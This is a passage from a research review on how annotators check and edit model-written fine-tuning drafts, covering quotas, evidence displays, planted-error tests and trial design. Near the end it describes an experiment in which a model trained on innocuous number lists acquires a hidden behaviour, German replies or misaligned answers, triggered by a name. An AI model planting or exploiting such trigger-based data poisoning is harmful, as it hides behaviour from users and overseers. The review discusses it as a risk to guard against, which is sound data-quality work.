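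No study seems to have tested whether a quota makes annotators catch more errors, and there is good reason to doubt that it would. An annotator could meet a 20% quota on the landlord draft by changing about 60 words without correcting the deadline. If the draft were already sound, the quota would force the annotator to overcorrect it.

Annotators would find a quota easier to meet with repetition, since they would learn which edits are quickest. HelpSteer3 suggests that these may be deletions. Wang and colleagues identified 3,274 replies that had first received a bad edit and later a good one. The bad edits shortened the reply by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened it by 33, a difference they attribute partly to deletion being easier than writing. A quota that counted changed words would have credited both kinds of edit, and the model trained on the data would then learn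 the annotators' shortcuts.

### One person flags, another repairs

When one person flags a fault and another repairs it, objecting takes less effort because the person who objects does not have to make the repair. HelpSteer3 divided the work this way between commenters and editors.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they themselves thought needed changing. When Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of these disagreements, the commenters were right much more often. The researchers write that this was probably because editors had an incentive not to identify problems that would require major edits, while commenters had no such incentive.

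This is the best support from a real annotation project for the idea that having to fix faults discourages people from finding them, but it isn't an experiment. Commenters outnumbered editors, since each edit drew on the three comments that agreed most about how helpful the reply was. The two groups also contained different people. For general topics, about 44% of editors but only 3% of commenters were in Mexico, so differences in training or language could explain some of the gap in quality.

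Separating flagging from editing creates new shortcuts. When flagging takes almost no effort, an annotator can flag every draft with "check the facts" and leave the thinking to someone else. The project should at least require the flagger to mark the passage and say what is wrong with it. HelpSteer3 also let commenters see two replies to the same prompt before they finalised their comments, partly to prevent harsh remarks about minor issues. The editor can take a shortcut too, by removing a flagged sentence instead of correcting it. Deleting the deadline from the landlord draft would resolve the flag but leave the tenant without the answer.

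Over hundreds of drafts, flaggers who never learn what happened to their flags may become careless and flag too much or too little. Editors should therefore be able to return a flag as mistaken, with a reason, and the flagger should see the result. This adds some work for both, so a project might separate the roles only for drafts where repairs are long or need a specialist.

How the project combines the flags also matters. Wang and colleagues set aside comments that disagreed with the majority because the outliers tended to be wrong in their early inspection. They also didn't send a reply for editing if most commenters found it perfect. Four annotators might praise the landlord draft for its clear answer while a fifth looks up the statute and finds that the deadline is 30 days. Under those rules, the fifth annotator's flag would never reach an editor. A project could avoid this by letting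 one flag with a source override any number of approvals, at least until somebody has read the source.

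## Showing evidence without a verdict

Putting the statute on the screen makes the 60-day deadline quicker to check. An annotator who sees only the passage from the statute has to compare it with the draft and draw the conclusion. If the software also displayed a verdict, such as "this deadline is wrong", the annotator could skip the reading and copy the verdict along with any mistake in it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues more generally for software that supplies evidence about the possible answers instead of recommending one. It concedes that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale, as annotation decisions often are.

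Withholding the verdict is a forcing function only in a loose sense. Any judgement has to come from the annotator, but the annotator can still accept the draft without reading the evidence. To meet the stricter definition that Ghosh and colleagues use, the project would also have to require an answer about each claim. Without that requirement, the design mainly removes an anchor, because there is no rating on the screen to influence the annotator's own. The draft itself is still an anchor. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) points out that generative AI often gives people a finished solution and involves them only afterwards, as editors. Annotators who see evidence in a side panel are still editing a finished draft.

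### Fact-checking Gemini's sentences

The best test of this design comes from Google DeepMind, where participants rated text written by a model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from replies Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. A second model, the checker, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, reasoned about each claim and rated the sentence. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common rating. They used the share of runs that agreed with that rating as the checker's confidence.

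The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while 475 online workers without help averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. It makes sense to leave such sentences to people, so the researchers asked what to show the people judging them.

The study had ten conditions with about 72 people in each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the checker's rating, whether or not the rater saw it.

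| What raters saw | Checker right | Checker wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is derived from the other figures in its row and was not itself published. Showing reasoning and judgements together helped most when the checker was right, but also did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing quotations alone gave about half that benefit, with no measurable harm.

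Showing search results without selected quotations made no difference, so much of the value seems to come from having a person or a tool find the relevant sentence. Showing the overall judgement alone did not significantly increase overreliance, but adding the checker's confidence did. In a "debate" condition, raters saw two outputs that argued for opposite ratings. This did not mislead them, but it did not help them either, perhaps because they had twice as much to read.

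The rates in the table also show when a verdict would be worth displaying. If q is the share of sentences the checker gets right, reasoning and judgements beat quotations alone when

86q + 45(1 − q) > 79.3q + 64(1 − q), or q > about 74%

On these sentences q was 60.5%, so quotations did better. This assumes that the rates stay the same on easier sentences, which they probably don't. Jain and colleagues did find that some of the fuller displays worked better where the checker was more confident, but on those sentences the checker was more accurate than the people it was helping.

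The evidence for quotations is weaker than it appears in the table. Their overall advantage over no help had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine displays to compare, one such result could easily arise by chance. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between quotations and the display with reasoning and judgements. The evidence that judgements with reasoning mislead people when the checker is wrong is much stronger (p < 0.001).

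In a follow-up, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the checker had got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but raters who saw reasoning and judgements relied on them too much with or without the bonus. This is evidence against the view that overreliance is mainly a choice about effort, since the bonus was far larger than those in the maze studies. But 80% was a high target for raters who averaged under 70% on the hardest sentences, and some may have thought they couldn't reach it.

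Every form of help made raters slower, and quotations slowed them more than several other displays did. In the first round, people without help rated about 25 sentences an hour, including the time for instructions. At that pace, a landlord draft of 15 sentences would take 36 minutes, compared with 92 seconds for an Italian dialogue. Few projects could spend that long on every sentence, so they would have to check only the claims that matter.

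### What practice changed

In a later round, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom had practised on this task or similar ones. Without help, they got 74.1% of the hard sentences right, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, judgements and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

That is almost the same accuracy as less practised raters had reached with a similar display (69.8%). The raters had improved and the display was no worse, but the checker's opinion stopped them from using what they had learned. Weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool, in which case the change is due less to learning than to who stayed.

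Practice probably also explains most of the study's headline two-point gain in accuracy. When people rated the 280 hard sentences with the help of quotations, and the checker rated the rest, accuracy over the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But the assisted ratings came from a later round than the unassisted ones. When the researchers ran both at the same time with practised raters, accuracy was 90.5% with help and 90.3% without.

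This is a serious limitation for annotation, because annotators practise all day. The fact-checking study at least followed its participants over several rounds, whereas de Jong (2026) observes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that forcing steps and similar methods have mostly been tested in single sessions. Quotations may be most useful to new annotators, or to experienced ones moving to an unfamiliar subject. Someone who has reviewed tenancy drafts for a month may already know where to find the deadline.

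### Explanations in place of sources

Other experiments have also found that explanations can make people accept errors, particularly when they can't see the source. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation without the article.

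The three groups averaged 86%, 83% and 81% accuracy, and these differences were not significant. Judging by the published averages, however, the groups made very different mistakes.

| What participants could open | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 19% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 60% | 2% | 25 seconds |

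People shown explanations were quick and rarely rejected right answers, but they accepted well over half of the wrong ones. If only 10% of answers had been wrong and these rates had held, explanations would have produced the highest accuracy, 92%, compared with 89% for the full article and 84% for the paragraphs, but would have let through more than twice as many errors as the article. A project that chose its review tool by accuracy could therefore pick the one that does the most damage to its training data.

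The comparison put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. But an ordinary model that wrongly gives a 60-day deadline would justify it just as readily. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, also found that people relied too much on wrong explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

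Explanations seem to do less harm when the source is beside them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and could click to open two evidence documents. Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Yet all groups followed wrong verdicts about equally often, at 32% to 39%.

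The raters at Google DeepMind had quotations on the screen and still followed the checker's wrong judgements, so showing sources does not fully protect against error. The sentences they judged were unusually hard, which may have made the checker's reasoning more tempting. The clearest practical lesson from Warren and colleagues is about layout, because about two-thirds of their participants opened all the evidence, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies they cite clicked on links to outside sources.

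### When a complete explanation works better

Withholding the AI's conclusion does not always help, as two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found. In one, 264 people looked for shortest paths with an AI's help, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations showed some of the AI's solution and left the rest to the participant. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, these reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it further.

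Both findings can be true because a complete solution means something different in each task. A full route on a map is both the AI's answer and the evidence for it, since anyone can trace the route and look for a shorter one. Someone who sees only half the route has less to check. A reader can likewise judge a corrected sentence by reading it. But the verdict "accurate" on a sentence about vitamins gives the reader nothing to check, and the reasoning behind it is only the model's account of the sources, which the reader can't verify without the sources themselves. This fits the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made mistakes easy to spot.

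No experiment appears to have tested this reconciliation directly, by varying both how much of a solution people see and how easily they can check it. If it is right, a project should withhold conclusions that annotators can't check and show the evidence as fully as possible. Results from Irons and colleagues are consistent with this. For short answers, such as a location, what people could open made little difference. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with three paragraphs, but that gap could be due to chance.

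Withholding the conclusion may only make people more reluctant to accept anything. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave people evidence for and against each possible answer with no recommendation. Their decisions became more accurate, but they slightly underused the AI when it was right. A 400-person experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) was less encouraging. It included advice that implied an answer without stating it, and the review concludes from it that adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. But hinting at an answer, unlike supplying evidence, makes readers do more work without giving them new information.

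### Sources beside each claim in the landlord draft

For the landlord draft, the software would pick out the factual claims and place a passage from a source beside each one. It would not rate the claims or the draft as a whole. The table shows what this display might contain, assuming the statute allows landlords to deduct for damage and unpaid rent.

| Claim in the draft | Passage beside it | What the annotator could conclude |
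|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 60 days to return the deposit | The sentence that sets a 30-day limit | The number is wrong |
| Keeping the whole deposit is illegal | The section on permitted deductions | It depends on facts the user hasn't given |
| This statute applies (implied) | The statute's title and the area it covers | The reply should ask where the flat is |

The first row is the simplest, because the annotator only has to notice the mismatch between 30 and 60. The other two show that a source can sometimes expose faults other than false statements. An annotator who reads about permitted deductions may realise that the draft has ignored the landlord's side. This depends on the software choosing a helpful passage and on the annotator thinking about it, so it isn't reliable.

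The panel would work like the display of quotations at Google DeepMind, but the researchers there asked raters to judge each sentence and discouraged them from skipping any. An annotator with an accept button can ignore the panel and approve the whole draft at once. For this reason, *VArify*, a system for checking AI answers about food science, combines its display of evidence with forcing steps. A project could lock both accepting and editing until the annotator has marked each important claim as supported, contradicted or not settled by the passage. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on fine-tuning drafts.

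A green tick, a "verified" label, or a colour that depends on whether the software has matched the claim to the passage is still a verdict. People may also trust a panel too much because it looks neat. *VArify* cites work by Li and colleagues in which experts placed too much trust in wrong model outputs that came with helpful-looking diagrams. Participants in Warren's study were more likely to believe evidence that contained statistics, although they didn't know where it came from. The panel should therefore name the source of each passage and leave a visible gap where the software has found nothing.

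Choosing which passages to show is also a kind of judgement. Irons and colleagues searched for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, and a search for "deposit 60 days" could easily find a law from another jurisdiction that does allow 60 days. The annotator would then have a real quotation supporting a false claim. Searching with the user's question and the statute the draft cites, without the number, would be safer. At Google DeepMind, software confirmed that each quotation matched the search results word for word, which prevents invented quotations but not irrelevant ones.

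### Tone, omissions and values

Sources help most with the factual errors in the earlier classification of faults. When a draft omits a question, there is no sentence to put a source beside, and no statute specifies how sympathetic a reply should be. The project could instead show one of its own guidelines, such as a rule about disputed facts, next to the sentence that calls the landlord's conduct illegal. Beck's participants missed most errors that depended on definitions at the bottom of the screen, so the rule probably has to appear beside the sentence it applies to.

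Questions about values are even harder, because they may have no right answer. Jain and colleagues argue that people will by definition stay more accurate than AI about human preferences, since those preferences determine which answer is right. That is true of people in general, but a single annotator still depends on the project's policy, and showing evidence can only remind the annotator of that policy.

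Model-written critiques could cover more kinds of fault than quotations can. For example, a critic model can write "the reply never asks where the flat is" or "this takes the tenant's account as fact". But a critique gives a verdict along with its reasons, much like the display that misled raters at Google DeepMind. Annotators could change sound text because the critique is mistaken, or assume that anything it doesn't mention is fine.

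Critics also tend to find something wrong whatever they read. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), language models that reviewed flawed claims always produced some criticism. In a human check of 100 of these reviews, 44 identified the real flaw and 56 criticised something else. Suppose a project had 1,000 drafts, 100 of them faulty, and its critic performed the same. Annotators would read 44 critiques that identified the real fault, 56 that missed it, and 900 about drafts with no serious fault, and they would soon learn to ignore the critiques. Critics may also miss omissions, as the AI reviewers in Litvak's test did.

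Results from practice are mixed. According to the summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, did better than individual people, but teams of people and CriticGPT did not beat CriticGPT alone. Still, if the critic is better than the annotators, a project can use it directly for the faults it catches well and save the annotators' time for other faults. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses a critic to select labels for people to redo, found that a different model selected them better than the model that wrote the labels. The study suggests that models favour their own output.

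Critiques seem safest when annotators see them only after reviewing the draft themselves. Each point would appear as a question about a particular sentence, such as "Does the law allow deductions?", and the annotator could dismiss any of them as mistaken. This way, critiques can point out omissions without influencing the annotator's first judgement. This recommendation is inferred from the studies of commit-first design. It would add time to every review, so a project might use it only for subjects where omissions do the most harm.

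### Choosing which drafts people see

A project can also use a model's judgement to choose what people review, without showing them that judgement. At Google DeepMind, people had to rate only 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%), and this raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a net gain of about 30 correctly rated sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set.

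By the same figures, routing misses more than half of the checker's errors. The checker was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The other 125 were sentences the checker was confident about, so no person would have looked at them. For example, a model that has learned a false deadline can answer "60 days" in all 50 attempts, and the draft would then skip human review because the answers matched.

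A model's confidence is an even worse guide on questions of tone. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a model on 18 labelling tasks. On an empathy task, the model gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of its labels for those items were right, barely above the 37% for the whole task. Confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking items on most of the other tasks. Routing by confidence might therefore find doubtful legal claims in a set of drafts but be useless for finding one-sided drafts.

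Some projects use other signs of error to choose what people review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which extracts data from historical documents, sends people the items on which independent models disagree and shows them both answers. This avoids presenting one suggestion as the default, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and people would not be sent those items. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses a model to pick out the entries in two logic datasets that are most likely to be wrong, so that people can relabel those first. If people miss more faults when faults are rare, this kind of selection also helps by making faults more common in the drafts they review.

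It would make sense to route fine-tuning drafts by the claims they contain as well as by the model's confidence. A reply that states a legal deadline or a dose could always go to a person, with the source shown beside it, however confident the model is. The project should also send people a random sample of the drafts the model is confident about, since otherwise nobody would find out how many are wrong.

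## Measuring whether a forcing step improves the data and the trained model

A team that adds a forcing step needs to know whether annotators now let fewer faults through. Annotation software already records how often annotators accept drafts, how much they edit, how long they take and how often they agree, but each of these figures can improve while checking gets worse.

### Four misleading measures

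Acceptance rate, the share of drafts that annotators approve unchanged, doesn't show whether they reject the right drafts. If 20% of drafts are faulty, an annotator who rejects exactly those drafts accepts 80%, and so does one who rejects every fifth draft without reading it. The rate also depends on the instructions. In HED-IT, the Italian dialogue project, editors left only 2.4% of the ChatGPT-generated dialogues unchanged. But Occhipinti and colleagues had asked the editors to cut repetition, stock endings and excessive politeness, so the low rate doesn't show that they would have noticed a false statement.

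Edit distance measures how much of a draft the annotator changed, usually as a share of its words. Like edit quotas, it misleads because an important correction can be small. Correcting the false deadline in the landlord reply changes only one word in 300.

The evidence on whether review time tracks accuracy is mixed. The total time participants spent on the emissions tables had almost no correlation with their accuracy, and Beck and colleagues found that people took an average of 55 seconds whether they judged a figure correctly or incorrectly. After adjusting for demographics and attitudes to AI, the researchers found that slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Time is an especially poor measure of whether a forced wait works, because the wait lengthens every review even if the annotator doesn't think during it.

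Agreement between annotators doesn't measure how many faults they miss, because people who see the same draft tend to miss the same faults. All four measures can still help a manager notice a change, such as an annotator's reviews suddenly taking ten seconds. To find out how many faults people miss, the project has to know where some of the faults are.

### How to plant an error

The most direct way to know which faults a draft contains is to plant them. A project would start with drafts that experts have found sound, then make a copy of each with a single fault added. The table shows how this could work for a corrected version of the landlord reply.

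| Kind of fault | How to plant it | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface slip | Repeat a sentence | The annotator removes the repetition |
| Factual error | Change the deadline from 30 days to 60 | The final reply no longer gives a false deadline |
| Broken guideline | Add a verdict on disputed facts | The annotator removes or softens the verdict |
| Omission | Delete the question about where the flat is | The final reply asks for the location |
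| Unwarranted agreement | Rewrite the reply so that it accepts the tenant's story | The final reply allows for the landlord's account |
| Pattern across drafts | Assemble ten disputes in which nearly every reply favours the tenant | The annotator reports the slant |

The last column matters because annotators often change a draft without fixing its fault. Where possible, the planted faults should copy mistakes that the drafting model has made, as Beck and colleagues did with their wrong figures. The project also needs to include sound drafts that experts have checked, so that it can measure overcorrection.

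### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have used planted errors on a far larger scale. Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that nobody could judge screeners by how many they find. Software therefore projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon onto 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and a message immediately tells them that the threat was a projection or that the bag needs a search. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener misses a projected image.

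Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to measure one person's detection rate. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill, not luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long should have reliability

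k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Reliability would be 0.32 with 20 projections and 0.82 with 200, according to the formula. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

An annotation project that planted errors in 3% of drafts would need about 3,300 drafts per person to reach 100 planted errors, or 85 hours at the pace of the Italian annotator. The project could compare two groups of annotators much sooner, because luck averages out over many people. A manager who disciplines an individual annotator for missing three of five planted errors is mostly reacting to chance.

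Planted errors also become less useful over time. The screeners' average detection rate rose past 90%, and the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned to recognise the stored images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. When nearly everyone finds nearly all the planted errors, the test no longer distinguishes between people. A project should therefore retire planted errors that annotators always catch and keep writing new ones.

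Unrealistic projections are a related problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. About a third looked artificial or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 8% of images with a bag and 65% of those with loose items in a tray. In text, an equivalent would be a reply with "60 days" in one sentence and "within a month" in the next. A few colleagues can screen for such giveaways by trying to pick out the planted drafts without looking anything up. If they do better than chance on factual errors, the drafts need more work.

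Screeners who detected more of the false threats were also more likely to detect real ones. The airport sent people through security with real prohibited items, and Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 of these covert tests to the screeners' records. A screener whose detection rate for false threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing. Success with planted errors therefore reflects some real detection skill, but screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the projections. A project should expect annotators to miss a larger share of natural faults than of planted ones, and it can check by having experts re-examine a random sample of approved drafts.

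Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that detection rates alone can mislead. A screener who becomes quicker to suspect a threat will detect more threats but also stop more harmless bags. Airports often can't count these false alarms because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. Annotation has a similar difficulty because people edit sound drafts for style, and someone has to judge which of those edits were needless.

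### How many to plant, and how to take them out

Planting more errors gives an answer sooner, but it also makes faults more common, which probably makes annotators more alert. This side effect is useful at airports, where it counteracts the low-prevalence effect, and in projects that plan to plant errors permanently. In a month-long test, however, it may make annotators look more careful than they will be afterwards. A rate of 3% to 5% seems a sensible compromise, though nobody has tested it on drafts. Annotators should know that some drafts contain planted errors, as the screeners did, since they may otherwise feel tricked.

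When screeners catch a projected threat, they have to inspect the same bag again without it. An annotator who has just found a planted error might assume that the rest of the draft is sound, so it is safer to send the original draft to a colleague and discard the altered copy along with any edits to it. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing was projected onto it. An annotator who learns that a draft contained no planted error could likewise assume that it is sound.

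The altered copies must never reach the training set. The project should list the planted drafts in a separate database, have the export program block them, and check the finished file against the list. A visible tag in the text would make the drafts easier to remove, but it would show annotators where to look and could make a leak worse.

This second danger comes from a result by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*. They had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested without the name, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The clean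 lists had taught it that the name made the difference. The effect was smaller for misaligned behaviour. Under the instruction that marked the bad examples, 16% of replies were misaligned when the training data included clean examples, compared with 7% when it didn't.

These were small models, and the number of marked examples mattered. The misalignment experiment needed only about 190 of them in a set of 970, but in another experiment, on old-fashioned bird names, the effect nearly disappeared when the researchers used 100 marked examples instead of 600. A few dozen leaked drafts among thousands would therefore probably have little effect. But a project can't count on its good drafts to dilute planted errors that share a marker. Using many different names, subjects and phrasings takes little effort and removes most of the risk.

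### Counting the faults that remain

With undercorrection and overcorrection measured, a project can estimate what share of drafts will still contain a fault after review:

p × u + (1 − p) × o × h

Here p is the share of drafts that arrive faulty, u is undercorrection, o is overcorrection, and h is the share of needless changes that do harm. In this formula, u must include drafts that the annotator changed without removing the fault. The formula assumes that each draft has at most one fault and that any replacement for a rejected faulty draft is sound.

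The translation study by Minder and colleagues gives a rough value for h. When the field experts changed text that was already sound, they made it worse 25% of the time. The translators did so 35% of the time.

Suppose a project has 10,000 drafts. Under ordinary review, annotators miss half of the faults (undercorrection) and needlessly change 10% of the sound drafts (overcorrection). A forcing step reduces undercorrection to 40% and raises overcorrection to 13%, changes roughly half as large as those in the meal experiment. A quarter of needless changes do harm. Annotators earn $20 an hour and review 39 drafts an hour, and the step adds 30 seconds to the review of each draft. The table shows what follows from these assumptions.

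| Drafts and review | Missed faults | Harmful changes | Faulty drafts left | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faulty, ordinary review | 1,500 | 175 | 1,675 | $5,100 |
| 30% faulty, forcing step | 1,200 | 228 | 1,428 | $6,800 |
| 3% faulty, ordinary review | 150 | 243 | 393 | $5,100 |
| 3% faulty, forcing step | 120 | 315 | 435 | $6,800 |

At the high fault rate, the step removes about 247 faulty drafts for an extra $1,667, or roughly $7 each. At the low rate, it costs the same but leaves 42 more faulty drafts than there would be without it. The step starts to help when about 7% of drafts are faulty. That threshold is lower than the 21% estimated from the meal experiment, mainly because most needless changes to text are harmless.

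In the low-rate example, only 300 of the drafts were faulty to begin with, so even ordinary review made the set worse. When drafts are very good, the most valuable improvement may be to stop annotators from changing sound text. Cutting overcorrection from 10% to 5% would prevent 121 harmful changes, four times the 30 extra faults that the forcing step catches.

The calculation treats a clumsy edit and a false legal deadline as equally harmful, which they usually aren't. If a missed fault does five times as much harm as a bad edit, ordinary review is well worth having at the low rate, and the forcing step adds a small gain. So a project team needs to decide how much worse a missed fault is before it can tell whether the step is working.

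### A trial with working annotators

No published trial appears to have measured these quantities for annotators who edit fine-tuning drafts. A useful trial would randomly assign annotators to three groups and give everyone the same sources beside the draft, so that the groups differ only in what they have to do.

| Group | What annotators do |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Edit the draft as usual, with the sources beside it |
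| Commit-first | Write four short notes before the draft appears, then edit it |
| Source check | Mark each important claim as supported, contradicted or not settled before they can accept or edit |

With enough annotators, a fourth group could simply wait 30 seconds, which would show whether the extra time explains any benefit. All groups should earn hourly pay, since piece rates would penalise the slower ones. Feedback on planted errors is itself an intervention, so every group should get the same amount.

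The main outcome would be the share of planted factual errors still present in the final replies. The researchers would separately measure omissions, unwarranted agreement, needless changes to sound drafts, new faults that annotators introduce, and the time annotators take. The people who score the final replies shouldn't know which group wrote them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in undercorrection from u₁ to u₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many planted errors:

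n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [u₁(1 − u₁) + u₂(1 − u₂)] ÷ (u₁ − u₂)²

For a fall from 50% to 40%, n is about 385. But this assumes independent judgements, and one careless annotator will miss many errors. The usual correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of planted errors that each annotator sees and r is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. If each annotator sees 20 planted factual errors and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, and each group needs about 1,120 planted errors, or 56 annotators. Beck and colleagues used a multiplier of only 1.25 when they planned their experiment, but their participants judged ten tables each. The value of 0.1 is a guess that a small pilot should replace.

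Sixty annotators per group, or 180 in total, would therefore be a reasonable size. Each could review 300 drafts a week for four weeks. Of these 1,200 drafts, 60 (5%) would contain planted errors, with 20 each of factual errors, omissions and unwarranted agreement. The reviewing would take each annotator about eight hours a week, or ten with a forcing step. The project would have paid for most of this work anyway. The two forcing steps would add about 1,200 hours, or $24,000, and experts would also have to prepare and score the test drafts.

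A four-week trial would also begin to show whether the effect lasts with repeated use, which almost none of the existing experiments can show. With these numbers, the trial could probably detect the complete loss of a ten-point benefit between the first week and the last, but it could easily miss the loss of half that benefit. Researchers should also record how long each annotator has been working. In a field study in Buser's thesis, screeners worked for up to an hour without a break, and their detection rate fell over the session only when they had to check many images per minute.

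### Do cleaner drafts make a better model?

Reducing faults in the training set is useful only if it leads to a better model. No study appears to have compared models trained on drafts reviewed with and without a forcing step. The closest evidence comes from HED-IT, which compared models trained on edited dialogues with models trained on unedited ones.

Two computational linguistics students edited about 9,300 dialogues. ChatGPT had generated roughly a third and rewritten another third from film scripts. The rest were excerpts from the scripts. The students deleted 23% of the dialogues and changed most of the others. Occhipinti and colleagues then fine-tuned open Pythia models of three sizes, from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one copy on edited dialogues and another on the same number of unedited ones.

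They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds the next words of a test dialogue easy to predict:

perplexity = exp(loss ÷ number of tokens)

Crowdworkers also used five-point scales to rate dialogues that the models wrote. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model trained on unedited dialogues, and the second is for the model trained on edited ones.

| Model size | Perplexity | Seems machine-written | Easy to understand |
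|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 14.0 → 11.6 | 4.24 → 4.14 | 2.99 → 2.98 |
| 6.9 billion | 13.1 → 10.5 | 4.04 → 3.89 | 3.43 → 3.38 |
| 12 billion | 11.7 → 11.0 | 4.08 → 3.93 | 3.45 → 3.49 |

Editing helped a little. The researchers conclude that larger models are less sensitive to data quality, and the perplexity results fit this, since the gain shrank from about 2.5 points to 0.7 as model size increased. The largest model also became more repetitive after training on edited dialogues, while the smaller ones became less so. But the human ratings don't follow this pattern, since the largest model gained as much in naturalness as the middle one and was the only one that became easier to understand.

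The perplexity comparison also has a serious flaw. Each model was tested on the same kind of dialogues it was trained on, and edited dialogues may be easier to predict. Unedited data did better on another measure, however. The largest model's top guess for the next word was right 62.7% of the time with unedited data and 61.2% with edited data. Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that predictable polite endings inflated the unedited score, and the gap almost disappeared when they ignored the last 30% of each dialogue.

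People who rated the training dialogues found the edited ones 0.42 points less machine-like than the originals. In the models' output, the difference was only 0.10 to 0.15 points, so perhaps a third of the improvement in the data reached the models. The editors worked on naturalness and coherence, so the improvement was in style. Nobody measured whether the models' statements were true. The models are also small and old by current standards.

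### How many wrong answers it takes

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four fields and varied the share with wrong answers. They then used another model to rate the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 new questions per field. The table gives the share rated poor or dangerous when the wrong training answers were obviously wrong.

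| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% |
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that performance degrades dramatically when 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect, but these results show almost no increase in bad answers until about half of the data was wrong. Subtle errors did even less damage at moderate levels. In law, no answers were poor or dangerous when half the training answers were subtly wrong.

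The models lost some quality at low error rates. The share of legal answers rated excellent fell from 78% for the original model to 9% after training on data of which 10% was obviously wrong. But no model was trained only on correct answers, so the drop may have come from fine-tuning on plainer text rather than from the errors.

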